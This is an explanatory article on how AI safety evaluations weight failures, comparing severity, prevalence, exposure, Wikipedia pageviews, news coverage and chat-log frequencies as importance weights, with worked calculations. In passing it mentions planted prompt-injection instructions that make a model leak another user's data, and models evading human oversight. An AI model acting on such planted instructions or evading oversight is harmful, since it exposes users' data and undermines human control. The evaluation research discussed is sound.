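# How AI evaluations decide which failures matter most

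## What it means to weight failures by importance

An AI evaluation is a test of how an AI system behaves. The most common kind, the benchmark, gives a model a fixed set of questions or tasks, grades each answer and turns the grades into a number, so that people can compare models. Safety benchmarks do this for harmful behaviour, such as explaining how to make a weapon, repeating a slur or inventing a drug dose. These failures differ in severity and frequency, but a single score combines them, so whoever builds the score must decide how much each kind counts. An importance weight is the number by which the builder multiplies a failure, or a category of failures, before adding up the results.

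Some evaluators publish their weights and argue for them. Many never mention weights at all, but their scores contain them anyway.

### Six terms that are easy to confuse

In an AI evaluation, the failure rate is the share of test items in a category on which the model fails. Similarly, if an inspector sends a pharmacist a hundred test prescriptions and the pharmacist fills two of them wrongly, the failure rate is 2%. Severity is how bad the consequence is if the failure happens. Giving a customer the wrong flavour of cough syrup annoys them, while giving them ten times the right dose of a blood thinner can kill them. Prevalence is how often a kind of request or situation occurs in real use. In winter, a pharmacy might sell cough syrup all day but dispense the blood thinner only twice a week.

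Exposure is the number of people or interactions that a failure could reach. A mistake on one label reaches one customer, but a misprint in the dosing chart that head office sends to every branch could reach thousands. Two AI models with the same failure rate can differ greatly in exposure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) estimated how US teenagers fare when they ask chatbots about a suicide attempt. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 each fell short of a "good" answer 12.5% of the time. The estimated monthly interactions were about 46,200 for the first and 2,300 for the second, since the first has about twenty times the share of users. These estimates are rough because they rely on an assumed number of conversations per teenager.

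Salience is how much attention a topic gets, regardless of how much harm it does. For example, Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023 with their coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer made up 56% of those deaths and got 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism got more than half of the coverage, in a year when terrorism killed 16 people in the country. News coverage doesn't need to match the number of deaths, and the article doesn't say it should. But coverage is misleading when used as a proxy for harm, meaning an easily measured substitute for something hard to measure.

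Expected harm is the probability of a failure multiplied by its severity, summed over the possible failures. Suppose the pharmacist gets the syrup wrong once in 100 prescriptions, causing one bad day, and the blood thinner wrong once in 10,000, causing the loss of 10,000 days of life. The expected harm per prescription is a hundredth of a day for the syrup and a full day for the blood thinner, so the rarer mistake has a hundred times the expected harm.

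Official definitions of risk come close to expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. The EU's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Similarly, *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes risk as a "composite measure" of probability and magnitude. Neither text specifies multiplication, and a regulator especially worried about catastrophes could reasonably give them more weight than their expected harm.

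### The weighted score

Most weighted evaluations use some version of one formula:

S = sum(w_k × f_k) / sum(w_k)

Here f_k is the failure rate in category k and w_k is the importance weight of that category. A lower S is better. Only the ratios between weights matter, because doubling every weight doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction. The weights can come from any source. If w_k is prevalence times severity, and the test measures failure rates accurately, S ranks models by expected harm per request. If w_k is salience, S ranks them by how much their failures would concern topics that people are already talking about.

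In a hypothetical evaluation, Model A fails 8% of the mild items and 1% of the severe ones, while Model B fails 2% of the mild items and 3% of the severe ones. The mild category has a fixed weight of 1, and the weight of the severe category varies.

| Weight on severe failures | Score of A | Score of B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 2.5% | B |
| 3 | 2.75% | 2.75% | tie |
| 24 | 1.28% | 2.96% | A |

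With a weight of w on severe failures, model A scores (8 + w) / (1 + w) and model B scores (2 + 3w) / (1 + w), where lower is better. The scores are equal at w = 3, which is the six-point gap on mild failures divided by the two-point gap on severe ones. B wins below that weight. A wins above it, when a point of severe failure counts for more than three points of mild failure. Of the published scales, one that weights failures 3:2:1 from worst to mildest would tie the models, and one that weights them 24:8:1 would put A far ahead.

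A weight in a sum sets how much improvement on one kind of failure makes up for a decline on another. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide for people who build country rankings, notes that in all such sums a deficit in one dimension can be offset by a surplus in another. At a weight of 3, a model that gets one point worse on severe items can keep the same score by getting three points better on mild ones. Some evaluators don't want this to be possible. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes separate limits on critical errors, such as a wrong amount or a lost minus sign. A model that exceeds a limit can't make up for it elsewhere. A limit of 2% on severe failures would reject model B at any weight. Lonkar also wants evaluators to fix their weights before they look at results. Anyone who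 has seen the four failure rates in the table can choose the winner by setting the weight above or below 3.

### Where the weights come in

A plain average of category scores still uses weights. It sets every w_k to 1, which treats a point of failure in any category as mattering as much as a point in any other. The OECD handbook calls weights "essentially value judgements" whatever method produced them, and warns that equal weighting may hide the lack of a basis for anything better. *Step 5*, a set of slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, points out that equal weights do not give categories equal influence on the result. In the example, the mild category moves the comparison by six points and the severe category by two, though both have a weight of 1.

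Choosing which categories to test is the first and crudest form of weighting, since any failure outside them gets a weight of zero. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks into the categories of model behaviour listed in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They found 104,640 questions bearing on the tendency to make things up, 31 on offensive hacking, 17 on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and none on evading human oversight. These counts don't represent AI testing as a whole, because most of the six benchmarks test general knowledge or reasoning, and AI companies test for dangerous capabilities separately. The team also left out SecureBio, a biosecurity test that its own survey shows OpenAI and Anthropic using. But a reader who treated these six benchmarks as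 a safety assessment would give no weight to whether a model evades human oversight.

When a benchmark reports the share of all its items that a model fails, each category counts in proportion to its number of items. A test with 900 mild items and 100 severe ones would give model A a failure rate of 7.3% and model B one of 2.1%. The two would tie only if the test had three severe items for every mild one. Averaging by category first removes this effect, but an item in a small category then counts more than one in a large category. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents doing office work, gives its six occupational domains equal weight, so each of the 11 tasks in human resources counts about twice as much as each of the 23 in procurement and operations. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) sets out three weightings for the task collection of METR, a group that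 measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Under the first, a family of 16 related tasks counts 16 times as much as a family of one, and under the second the two count the same. The third, which METR uses, is a compromise in which weight grows with the square root of a family's size, so the larger family counts four times as much.

The choice of weights can affect some of a benchmark's results more than others. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), a study of how well language models reproduce the values of people in different countries, ranked its models once with equal weight for each of 160 questions and once with equal weight for each of the 11 dimensions that group the questions. The two rankings by average accuracy were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.933, where 1 means an identical order. When the models were ranked by how evenly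 they represent different countries, the correlation was only 0.567. The paper calls its conclusions stable, which is fair for accuracy but overstates the stability of the second measure.

A third weight is the grade that each failure receives. Pass-fail grading, the most common practice, gives every failure the same grade. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or only on the proportion of passes and failures. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity. As an example of what this loses, they cite HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests and reports one attack success rate across very different kinds of harm.

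Two models with the same error rate can differ in how serious their errors are. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) graded factual errors on a nine-level scale from 0 to 4, so that a wrong date and an invented court ruling would not count the same. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both erred on 58.6% of questions, but severe errors made up a larger share of DeepSeek's total, judging by how slowly its errors became less frequent as severity increased. Three human raters agreed well with one another on the grades, which suggests that people can tell big errors from small ones. The ranking of models is less reliable, since merging the nine levels into five produced a ranking that barely correlated with the original (0.16).

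Weights are most visible in the final sum. *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which tests whether models write secure code, multiplies medium, high and critical flaws by 1, 2 and 4. It also gives an unweighted score so that readers can see whether the multipliers changed the ranking. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests AI agents on building financial spreadsheets, uses a fixed formula with constants that its finance experts chose by judgement. The accuracy of the final calculation gets 10.36% of the total weight, about 130 times the 0.08% given to the right file extension.

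The kind of average a benchmark uses also affects how much each failure counts. SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of how much AI agents can speed up existing software, uses a harmonic mean, which divides the number of tasks by the sum of the reciprocals of their scores. A task with a score of 1 adds 1 to the denominator, and a task with a score of 0.01 adds 100. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) found that the ten lowest-scoring of the 498 tasks accounted for 58.5% to 82.8% of the denominator, depending on the agent. Penalizing bad slowdowns is defensible, as the paper grants, but a reader could easily mistake the overall score for a summary of all 498 tasks.

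Finally, developers weight failures when they decide which to fix first, and these weights need not be numbers. Microsoft rates security flaws in its AI systems from low to critical and uses the ratings to help sort reports. A flaw is critical if an attacker can plant instructions that make a model leak another user's data without any action by that user, but drops one level to important if the user has to click on something first. Microsoft classes reports of harmful content only as in scope or out of scope, without a severity rating, and its list of concerns includes both inappropriate language and help with chemical and biological weapons. Staff presumably still decide which of those to look at first, but the published scheme gives no order.

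Every method of setting weights raises two questions. The first is whose judgement sets w_k. Finance experts set the weights in the spreadsheet benchmark, while NIST's guidance leaves the decision to each organisation, which is to give the most urgent attention to the risks that it "determines to be highest". Other evaluators base their weights on users' habits, public attention or the output of another language model. The second question is what happens to failures that are rare but severe. If a model fails once in 10,000 times and the test has 200 items of that kind, f_k will almost certainly come out as zero, and multiplying it by w_k will still give zero, however large the weight. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of medical advice from AI, raises a similar objection to reviewing samples of a model's answers by hand, which lets reviewers judge the harm in the cases they see but gives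 them no systematic way to find the rare, severe ones.

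## Wikipedia pageviews and public attention as measures of importance

Wikipedia pageviews count how many times people opened a given article on a given day. The counts are public and free, and they cover millions of subjects. Researchers who test language models began using them because they help predict which facts a model will get wrong. Some researchers have since used them for a different purpose, to decide which topics matter.

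### How pageviews came into AI tests

The usual starting point is PopQA, a set of about 14,000 short questions that Mallen and colleagues published in 2023. They generated the questions from Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia, and recorded the pageviews of each question's subject. They wanted to know when a model can answer from memory and when it should look the answer up. Models recalled facts more reliably about subjects with more pageviews. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) credits PopQA with making pageviews the field's standard measure of popularity. But Mallen's team used pageviews to explain errors and did not claim that an error about a popular subject is worse.

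An evaluator can use pageviews to choose test items, to report results separately for popular and obscure subjects, or to multiply each failure by its subject's views. Only the last use is fully an importance weight, though the first comes close.

*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) uses Wikipedia pageviews to choose test topics. GPT-4 proposes topics, and a filter drops any whose Wikipedia article has fewer than 500,000 views. The system then searches the remaining topics for ones on which models do badly or rank in an unexpected order. The paper calls the filter "salience" and describes it as a measure of a topic's importance. Salience has only two values, so the Permian extinction, with 1.6 million views, counts no more than Fordism, the method of mass production named after Henry Ford, with half a million. Fordism was a useful find because Google's Gemini Pro, which had an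 average rank of 6 on existing economics tests, fell to 16 on this topic.

The team also paid crowd workers to rate how important the questions were. On average, the ratings matched those for MMLU, a widely used benchmark of exam questions. This is decent evidence that the filter keeps out trivia. But the workers never saw the topics the filter removed, so their ratings can't show whether any of those were important.

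Li and colleagues' work is one of the clearest cases of using pageviews to measure importance, but they dropped pageviews when they turned from general knowledge to safety, which includes the failures that safety researchers worry about most. For safety, they took their idea of a harmful topic from the categories of existing safety datasets, then went through the proposed topics by hand and removed any that seemed unimportant or harmless. The remaining topics included cryptocurrency scams and ways of repeating past disasters.

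### Rivers, disasters and cars

Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) use pageviews in *The Chronicles of RIDIC* both to choose items and to split the results. They began with all the rivers, natural disasters and car models in Wikidata that have an English Wikipedia article. They ranked the items in each class by their 2024 pageviews and divided them into a head, a torso and a tail, each with a third of the views. The heads contain only 81 of 40,914 rivers, 267 of 7,347 cars and 20 of 3,706 disasters.

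The team drew 1,000 subjects from each class and asked three models to write about them. Another language model extracted the factual claims from each response, usually 25 to 30, and checked each one against Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. When writing about disasters in English, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 88% in the head, 85% in the torso and 63% in the tail. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model from Meta, scored 72%, 70% and 43%.

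Part of that drop may come from the checking, because obscure subjects tend to have short articles and a true claim can fail for lack of supporting text. When the team added Wikipedia search results to the evidence, Llama's score in the tail rose from 43% to 48%, and its gap between head and tail narrowed from 29 points to 22. But models also did worse in the tail on a simpler test that avoids this problem, so the checking doesn't explain the whole drop. The team compared the river lengths that models gave with those in Wikidata, and Llama's typical error grew from 84 km for the most popular rivers to 223 km for the least popular, even though the popular ones are generally longer.

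Reporting the tiers separately lets readers decide for themselves which disasters matter more. They can look at the tail for obscure disasters or the head for famous ones.

### What happens when views become weights

Published benchmarks that weight failures by pageviews are hard to find, though some come close. For example, *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring* (2026) multiplies a candidate answer's popularity by its plausibility, but it does this to estimate the question's difficulty, which is unrelated to how much a wrong answer matters.

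*From Data to Knowledge* (2025) does propose a weighted score, based on how often a fact appears in a model's training text instead of on pageviews. It sorts facts into groups by frequency and gives each group the weight

w = exp(−0.05 × l)

where l is the lowest frequency in the group. A group that starts at one appearance gets a weight of 0.95, and a group that starts at 100 gets 0.007. Rare facts therefore count for far more than common ones, because the aim is to see how efficiently a model learns from few examples. An evaluator with a different aim could put the same frequencies in the opposite order. Popularity data can supply the size of a weight, but someone still has to decide whether popular subjects should count for more or for less.

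The RiDiC results make it possible to work out what view weights would do. Since each tier holds a third of the views, weighting by views comes to the same thing as giving the three tiers equal weight. For GPT-5 on disasters in English, counting every unsupported claim as a failure, the result is:

| | Head | Torso | Tail | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in the tier | 12% | 15% | 37% | |
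| Weight if every sampled disaster counts equally | 2% | 9% | 89% | 34% |
| Weight if every view counts equally | 33% | 33% | 33% | 21% |

GPT-5 looks much better under view weights because they shift the emphasis to subjects it already does well on. It still leads the other two models, since it does best in every tier. The weights have a larger effect on what a developer would want to fix. The 20 disasters in the head carry as much total weight as the roughly 3,600 in the tail, so an average disaster in the head counts as much as about 180 in the tail. A developer could raise the score noticeably by improving its model's performance on those 20 articles.

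The view-weighted figure estimates exposure to unsupported claims. If people asked GPT-5 about disasters in the same proportions in which they open the articles, about 21% of the claims they received would lack support. For a question-answering system, this may be a more useful number than 34%. However, it doesn't account for severity, so to estimate expected harm, an evaluator would also need to know how much each error would harm the person who believes it.

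### How uneven the counts are

Views are spread very unevenly across Wikipedia. *On the Value of Wikipedia as a Gateway to the Web* (Piccardi, Redi and colleagues, 2021) analysed English Wikipedia's traffic from 24 March to 21 April 2019. Half of its 5.8 million articles had fewer than 42 views in that time, and 90% had fewer than 894. The 1,550 most popular articles, about one in 4,000, received 10% of all views.

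The article on the eighth season of *Game of Thrones*, which began that April, had 2.6 million views, about 62,000 times as many as the median article. If an evaluation weighted errors in proportion to views, a model would lose less for getting 60,000 subjects with median views wrong than for getting this one season wrong.

AutoBencher's threshold of 500,000 views looks high compared with these figures. An article with 894 views in four weeks got more views than nine in ten articles, but at that rate it would take over 40 years to reach the threshold.

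Evaluators can reduce the imbalance by taking logarithms. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the television season scores 6.4 and the midpoint article 1.6, so the ratio falls from 62,000 to about 4. Both versions use the same public data, so the data can't be used to decide which is right. On the logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in readers adds the same amount of importance, whether it is from 10 to 100 or from 100,000 to a million. That is hard to defend as a measure of exposure, although it may produce a more sensible-looking list. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* rescales the counts to run from 0 to 1, which makes different topics easier to compare. But if an evaluator rescales raw counts this way, nearly every article ends up close to 0.

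Pageviews don't match harm among the disasters in RiDiC. The head includes the 1958 earthquake and megatsunami in Lituya Bay, Alaska, which killed five people and sent water more than 500 metres up a mountainside. The tail includes the 1977 earthquake in Vrancea, Romania, which killed more than 1,500 people, most of them in Bucharest. More people probably read about Lituya Bay because its wave set a record.

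Braslavski and colleagues don't give the view count for the Romanian earthquake's article, but their totals imply a maximum. Disaster articles had 63.4 million views in 2024, about 21 million of them in the torso. At least 92 disasters share those 21 million views, so the least viewed of them had at most about 230,000, and no article in the tail, including the earthquake's, had more than that. The *Game of Thrones* article had 2.6 million views in four weeks of 2019, at least eleven times as many as the earthquake's article had in all of 2024.

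Death tolls aren't the right weights either, because the severity of an error depends on what the person asking will do with the answer. A wrong date for the 1977 earthquake hurts nobody today, but a wrong answer about whether an apartment block it damaged is safe to live in could get people killed. Weighting by pageviews or deaths would treat the two errors as equal, since both concern the same earthquake.

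### What readers look up

Some of the distortion is predictable, because readers' tastes are predictable. *We Need a Woman in Music* (Houtti, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways of deciding which Wikipedia articles deserve the most work: pageviews from August 2019 to July 2020, the number of edits, a measure based on links between articles, and a list of "vital articles" that experienced editors draw up by discussion. The subjects that did best on pageviews included film, comedy, television, pop music, biography, the United States, California and the NBA. Those that did best on the editors' list were anthropology, philosophy, the history of science, science and sociology.

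The most-viewed articles were also geographically unbalanced. The team sorted articles tied to countries into the Global North and the Global South, roughly the developed and developing countries. Among the articles ranked 11th to 1,000th by views, those about the Global South made up less than 10%. In the larger groups further down, which extend to 50,000th place, their share was between 16% and 19%. The editors' list was more balanced overall.

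On gender, however, the editors' list was more skewed than the pageview ranking. Women were the subjects of 32% of the biographies among the 50,000 most viewed articles, compared with 16.5% of those on the editors' list and 18.5% of all biographies on English Wikipedia. At the list's third level, which brings the total to 1,000 articles, the share was 8.9%. Replacing a popularity count with a panel of knowledgeable people can therefore remove one bias and introduce another.

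Readers also look up subjects they might not want to discuss. Champion and Hill (2023), in *Taboo and Collaborative Knowledge Production*, identified taboo subjects using dictionary entries for euphemisms. The definition of "passed away", for instance, mentions death, which points to the article on death. Ranked by monthly views, with 1 as the most viewed, articles on taboo subjects had a median rank of 11,525, compared with 39,017 for a comparison group. Champion and Hill had predicted that taboo subjects would get more views, partly because reading a website feels private.

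This bias may be welcome for AI safety, because taboo subjects include mental health, sexual abuse and extremism. A bad chatbot answer on these subjects can do serious harm, and people may be reluctant to tell a pollster what they want to know about them. However, pageview counts can't separate those readers from the merely curious, and Champion and Hill's taboo group also contains the article on hell.

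Public attention to news events differs from their importance over time and between places. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026) introduces a score called NameRank, the share of a panel of 36 models that can state a specific, correct and hard-to-guess fact about a subject. The paper compares the scores of 258 news events from 2021 to 2023 with each event's pageviews over about a year. The average score was 0.61 for the least viewed tenth of events, which had around 2,400 views each, and 0.95 for the most viewed tenth, which had around 3.3 million each.

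A short burst of intense interest mattered more for recognition than a long period of moderate interest. The number of views on an event's busiest day explained 34% of the variation in recognition, and adding how long the interest lasted explained only another 4.5%. A hazard that persists for years without any one day of alarm would score low on such a measure. The pattern also fits the RiDiC calculation, in which weighting by views made GPT-5 look better by emphasizing what the model knew.

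Li and Shi acknowledge that they counted only views of English articles, so an event that was enormous in one country but little noticed elsewhere appears in their data as one that drew little attention. Their sample also leaves out events that never got an English article or had fewer than 1,000 views. At the same number of views, models recognized events in South and Southeast Asia somewhat less often than events in the English-speaking countries of North America and Oceania. Differences for the other regions were too small to distinguish from chance.

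Pageviews from different language editions of Wikipedia can produce different orders of importance. In RiDiC, the correlation between English and Chinese pageviews was 0.62 for rivers, 0.60 for cars and only 0.16 for disasters. English pageviews are therefore a very poor guide to which disasters Chinese readers look up. Of the three classes, disasters are the closest to what a safety evaluator might want to weight.

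Other measures of popularity don't support the pageview ranking either, because they correlate only weakly with it. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found a correlation of 0.34 between a subject's 2024 pageviews and how often its name appears in a sample of 200,000 Wikipedia articles. The correlation between pageviews and the number of links to the subject in a database of facts was 0.26. Subjects such as ESPN and Dell Technologies had many links but appeared only once in the sampled text. If an evaluator says only that a benchmark weights topics "by popularity", readers can't predict the weights well, because they don't know which measure was used.

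### News coverage as an alternative

News coverage may not be a better guide to importance than readers' curiosity, even though newspapers and broadcasters employ people to decide what matters. Our World in Data found that heart disease and cancer receive a small share of American coverage, and studies of disasters show that coverage also depends heavily on where people die.

Eisensee and Strömberg's 2007 analysis of American television news found that a disaster in Africa may need a death toll 40 times as high as one in Eastern Europe to get the same coverage, according to the summary in *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The difference in coverage also affected how much humanitarian aid the victims received. If an evaluator weighted questions about disasters by this coverage, an African disaster that killed 4,000 people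 would count about as much as an Eastern European one that killed 100.

The exact multiple may be inaccurate, because Cai's team tested the 2007 study's keyword method of finding relevant news reports and found significant errors. They then used a language model to match articles in English, Spanish and French to 470 disasters and terrorist attacks from the first half of 2020. Coverage rose with the number of deaths, but also with the affected country's GDP and how much it traded with the country reporting the news. Their results suggest that African disasters get less attention more because of low GDP than because of location.

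German newspapers also favour nearby and wealthy places. In *How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands*, Madureira, Niekler and colleagues (2026) collected almost 55,000 German-language articles from 2000 to 2024 about landslides outside Germany and grouped them into 4,567 bursts of coverage. They compared these with an international database of recorded disasters and a World Bank model that estimates how often landslides occur.

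| | German news coverage | Recorded landslide disasters | Modelled landslides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 36% | 8% | 8% |
| Asia | 32% | 53% | 58% |
| Global North | 46% | 14% | 24% |

Some of the difference arises because the disaster database has strict entry rules, such as a minimum of ten deaths, while a German newspaper may well report a rockslide that hurts nobody but blocks a road in Austria that its readers might use. However, the model should include small landslides as well as large ones, and it also places only 8% of them in Europe. More than 92% of the coverage concerned countries with a high landslide risk, and most countries got about as much coverage as their landslides would predict. Coverage can therefore be a fair guide to where a hazard exists without accurately reflecting how much of it each place suffers.

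Pageviews and the volume of news coverage also correlated only weakly (0.33) across the 118 news events for which Li and Shi could compare them. They attribute most of the weakness to their news search, which looked for an event's exact name and missed reports that described it in other words. Until someone does a cleaner comparison, evaluators can't assume that one measure can substitute for the other.

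### Matching failures to articles

Rivers and car models have their own articles, so their pageviews are fairly easy to look up. But English Wikipedia lists eight rivers called Colorado, and an evaluator who picks the wrong one gets the wrong count. Pageviews for a news event can be split between several articles. Li and Shi give the example of the police killing of Tyre Nichols in Memphis, which has a separate article from the protests that followed.

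Broader topics are harder to match to Wikipedia articles. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) tested which social issues make chatbots refuse to answer. They began with 401 research topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and added 20 topics that are heavily censored on the Chinese web, because Pew's list reflects an American point of view. They then searched Wikipedia for articles on each topic, but didn't use pageviews. A search for "Non-U.S. Governments" returned only articles about the US government, and the results for "U.S. Global Image" included image segmentation, a technique in computing. The team had to choose the articles for such topics by hand.

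Kinds of AI failure would be even harder to match to Wikipedia articles. An evaluator who wanted to use pageviews to weight evasion of human oversight could choose the article on AI alignment, AI takeover or the *Terminator* films, and each would give a different weight. If no article seems close enough, the weight may drop to zero. *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring* assigns zero popularity to any answer without a Wikipedia page. That default is sensible for quiz answers, but in a safety evaluation it would give no weight to a hazard that nobody had written about yet.

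Pageview counts are also changing for reasons unrelated to importance. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that human pageviews over the previous few months were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. It attributed the fall to people getting answers from AI systems and search engines, and to younger people turning to social media. After improving its bot detection, the Foundation also found that much of an apparent surge in human readers in May and June 2025 came from bots.

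A uniform 8% fall in pageviews would leave the ratios between weights unchanged, but an uneven fall could distort them. If people now ask chatbots quick factual questions but still open long Wikipedia articles about actors and television series, pageviews will undercount the questions that chatbots receive. Using a fixed period, such as 2015 to 2024, keeps the weights stable but makes them outdated. If an evaluator adds up the views over that decade, a hazard that first got an article in January 2024 will have one year of views, compared with ten for a topic covered throughout.

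### The case for pageviews

Still, pageviews have advantages over most other sources of weights. Li and Shi chose them over Google Trends, which reports only relative search popularity and limits how much data researchers can download. Wikipedia's pageview records are absolute counts in a public archive, so anyone can repeat the calculation years later and get the same answer. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, which tests 22 models from different developers, adds that the counts come from outside the models. A measure based on one model's training data might work well for that model but be misleading for the others.

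Pageviews also make it harder to pick weights that put a favoured model first, because the counts come from millions of strangers and evaluators can't adjust them. The evaluator still chooses the language edition, the period, the matching articles and whether to take logarithms, and one of those choices can shrink the ratio from 62,000 to 4. But the evaluator can publish these few general rules before testing begins, and critics can redo the calculation with different ones.

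The strongest argument for using Wikipedia pageviews is that they record what large numbers of people wanted to know. Someone who reads about a disease, a war or an election on Wikipedia could easily have asked a chatbot instead, and more and more people do. For a test of general knowledge, where most errors do about the same harm, it makes sense to give more weight to errors that more people are likely to encounter.

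The argument for using pageviews to measure importance gets weaker as errors differ more in how much harm they can do. It also covers only part of what people do with AI. People read encyclopedia articles to learn about a subject, but they also ask chatbots for help with a tax return, a phishing email or a child's fever, and encyclopedia traffic doesn't measure how often. Chat logs and incident databases are more direct evidence of that behaviour.

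## Weighting by how often people ask and what gets reported

Yu and colleagues propose using chat logs to turn the pass-fail rates of safety benchmarks into estimates of how often a failure would occur in real use. Their formula is:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The refusal rate is the share of harmful test prompts in a category that a model refuses, and the failure rate is one minus the refusal rate. If a model answers 10% of the harmful requests in a category, and those requests make up 1% of all real queries, about one query in 1,000 ends in a harmful answer. The importance weight of each category is its prevalence, meaning its share of real queries.

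### Recomputing the example

The team's main example is Claude 3 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. The refusal rates come from AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies. It counts ambiguous answers as failures along with harmful ones. The prevalence figures come from *WildChat* (2024), a collection of a million conversations that people had with two free chatbots running OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

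Two of the four published results don't follow from the formula. The main table gives a calibrated frequency of 0.0115 for violence and extremism and 0.0012 for sexual content, but its own inputs produce about 0.0015 and 0.0090. The paper's appendix reveals the cause. It lists Haiku's refusal rate as 0.806 for sexual content and 0.848 for violence, and the main table has these two rates, and the results calculated from them, in each other's rows. With the appendix's rates, the formula gives:

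| Category | Failure rate | Prevalence | Failures per million queries | Severity multiplier needed to match sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 19.4% | 5.93% | 11,500 | 1 |
| Violence and extremism | 15.2% | 0.79% | 1,200 | 10 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 69 | 170 |
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 11 | 1,050 |

Sexual content failures are about ten times as frequent as violence and extremism failures, though the main table would lead readers to think violence and extremism the most frequent. Self-harm failures are the least frequent. A self-harm failure would have to be about 1,050 times as severe as a sexual content failure for the two categories to count equally (about 820 times with the main table's swapped rates). Many people would accept that ratio if the self-harm failure helped someone attempt suicide and the sexual content failure gave an adult an explicit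 story they asked for. But the formula has no term for severity, even though Yu and colleagues note that a rare catastrophe may matter more than a frequent minor harm.

They also say that calibration preserves the ranking of models. This is true within a category, where every model's failure rate gets the same multiplier, but adding up the categories can change the ranking. The appendix has figures for Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, and Meta's Llama 3 8B. Opus failed less often on self-harm (2.2% against 10%), hate (9% against 17.8%) and violence (17.2% against 20.7%). Llama failed less often only on sexual content (19.8% against 31.2%). With equal weights, Opus has the lower average failure rate, at 14.9% against 17.1%. When the categories are weighted by prevalence, Llama has the lower rate, at about 14 failures per 1,000 queries against 20, because sexual content gets 86% of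 the total weight.

Yu and colleagues add severity in a second example, which estimates a company's yearly liability for copyright infringement. They multiply a model's failure rate on copyright prompts (0.6%) by the share of queries that try to trick a model into breaking its rules (about 1%), the chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit (0.2%), 3.6 million queries a year and a typical damages award of $31,591. This gives around $10,000 a year. They had no figure for how many of the trick queries concern copyright, so they counted all of them, which probably makes the estimate too high. Using the typical award makes it too low, because that figure is the midpoint of the awards on a logarithmic scale. An expected loss needs the ordinary average, which a few awards in the millions could make around ten times as large.

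### What chat logs leave out

WildChat's users weren't typical. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) explains that the chatbots were free, required no account and didn't have the usual limits on use. It also reports that heavy users account for more of the data than they do in a random sample of Microsoft's Bing Copilot logs. The WildChat team warns that anonymity may have attracted people with toxic requests. The 5.93% figure for sexual content, which decided the comparison between Opus and Llama, could therefore be well above the share on a chatbot that people use at work or under their own name.

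Some of the traffic may not be conversation. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) traced huge spikes late in an expanded version of WildChat to many prompts that used identical templates for tasks such as translation, and dropped everything from September 2024 onwards. Leaving those prompts in would make every harmful category look rarer. The ratios between weights would hardly change, but the estimated number of failures per million queries would fall.

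Other public logs have different gaps. *ShareChat* (2025) collects conversations that users of five chatbots chose to make public, and few people would publish a conversation about wanting to die. Measured rates of toxic language also depend on the detection software. On four of the five platforms, one program gave higher rates for users' messages, while another gave higher rates for the chatbots' replies.

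Detection errors have the largest effect on the rarest categories. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If that figure is exactly right, a detector that catches every such message but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would report a prevalence of about 0.15%, tripling the category's weight. Counting people instead of messages also gives the category a larger share. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, which is a higher percentage despite the narrower definition.

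The calibrated frequency can be wrong even if the prevalence figure is exact, because the formula assumes that a model fails on real requests as often as it fails on test prompts. Benchmark builders often choose prompts for their difficulty. OpenAI's updated GPT-5 model scored 91% on the company's test of more than 1,000 difficult self-harm conversations, but OpenAI says that error rates on such tests don't represent average traffic.

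In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI avoid this assumption by measuring both factors at once. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Because the conversations are a random sample of traffic, the share of bad replies estimates how often users will see them. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate later rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, covers only banned content, such as sexual material. In those categories, it predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, little better than chance, compared with 92% for the new method.

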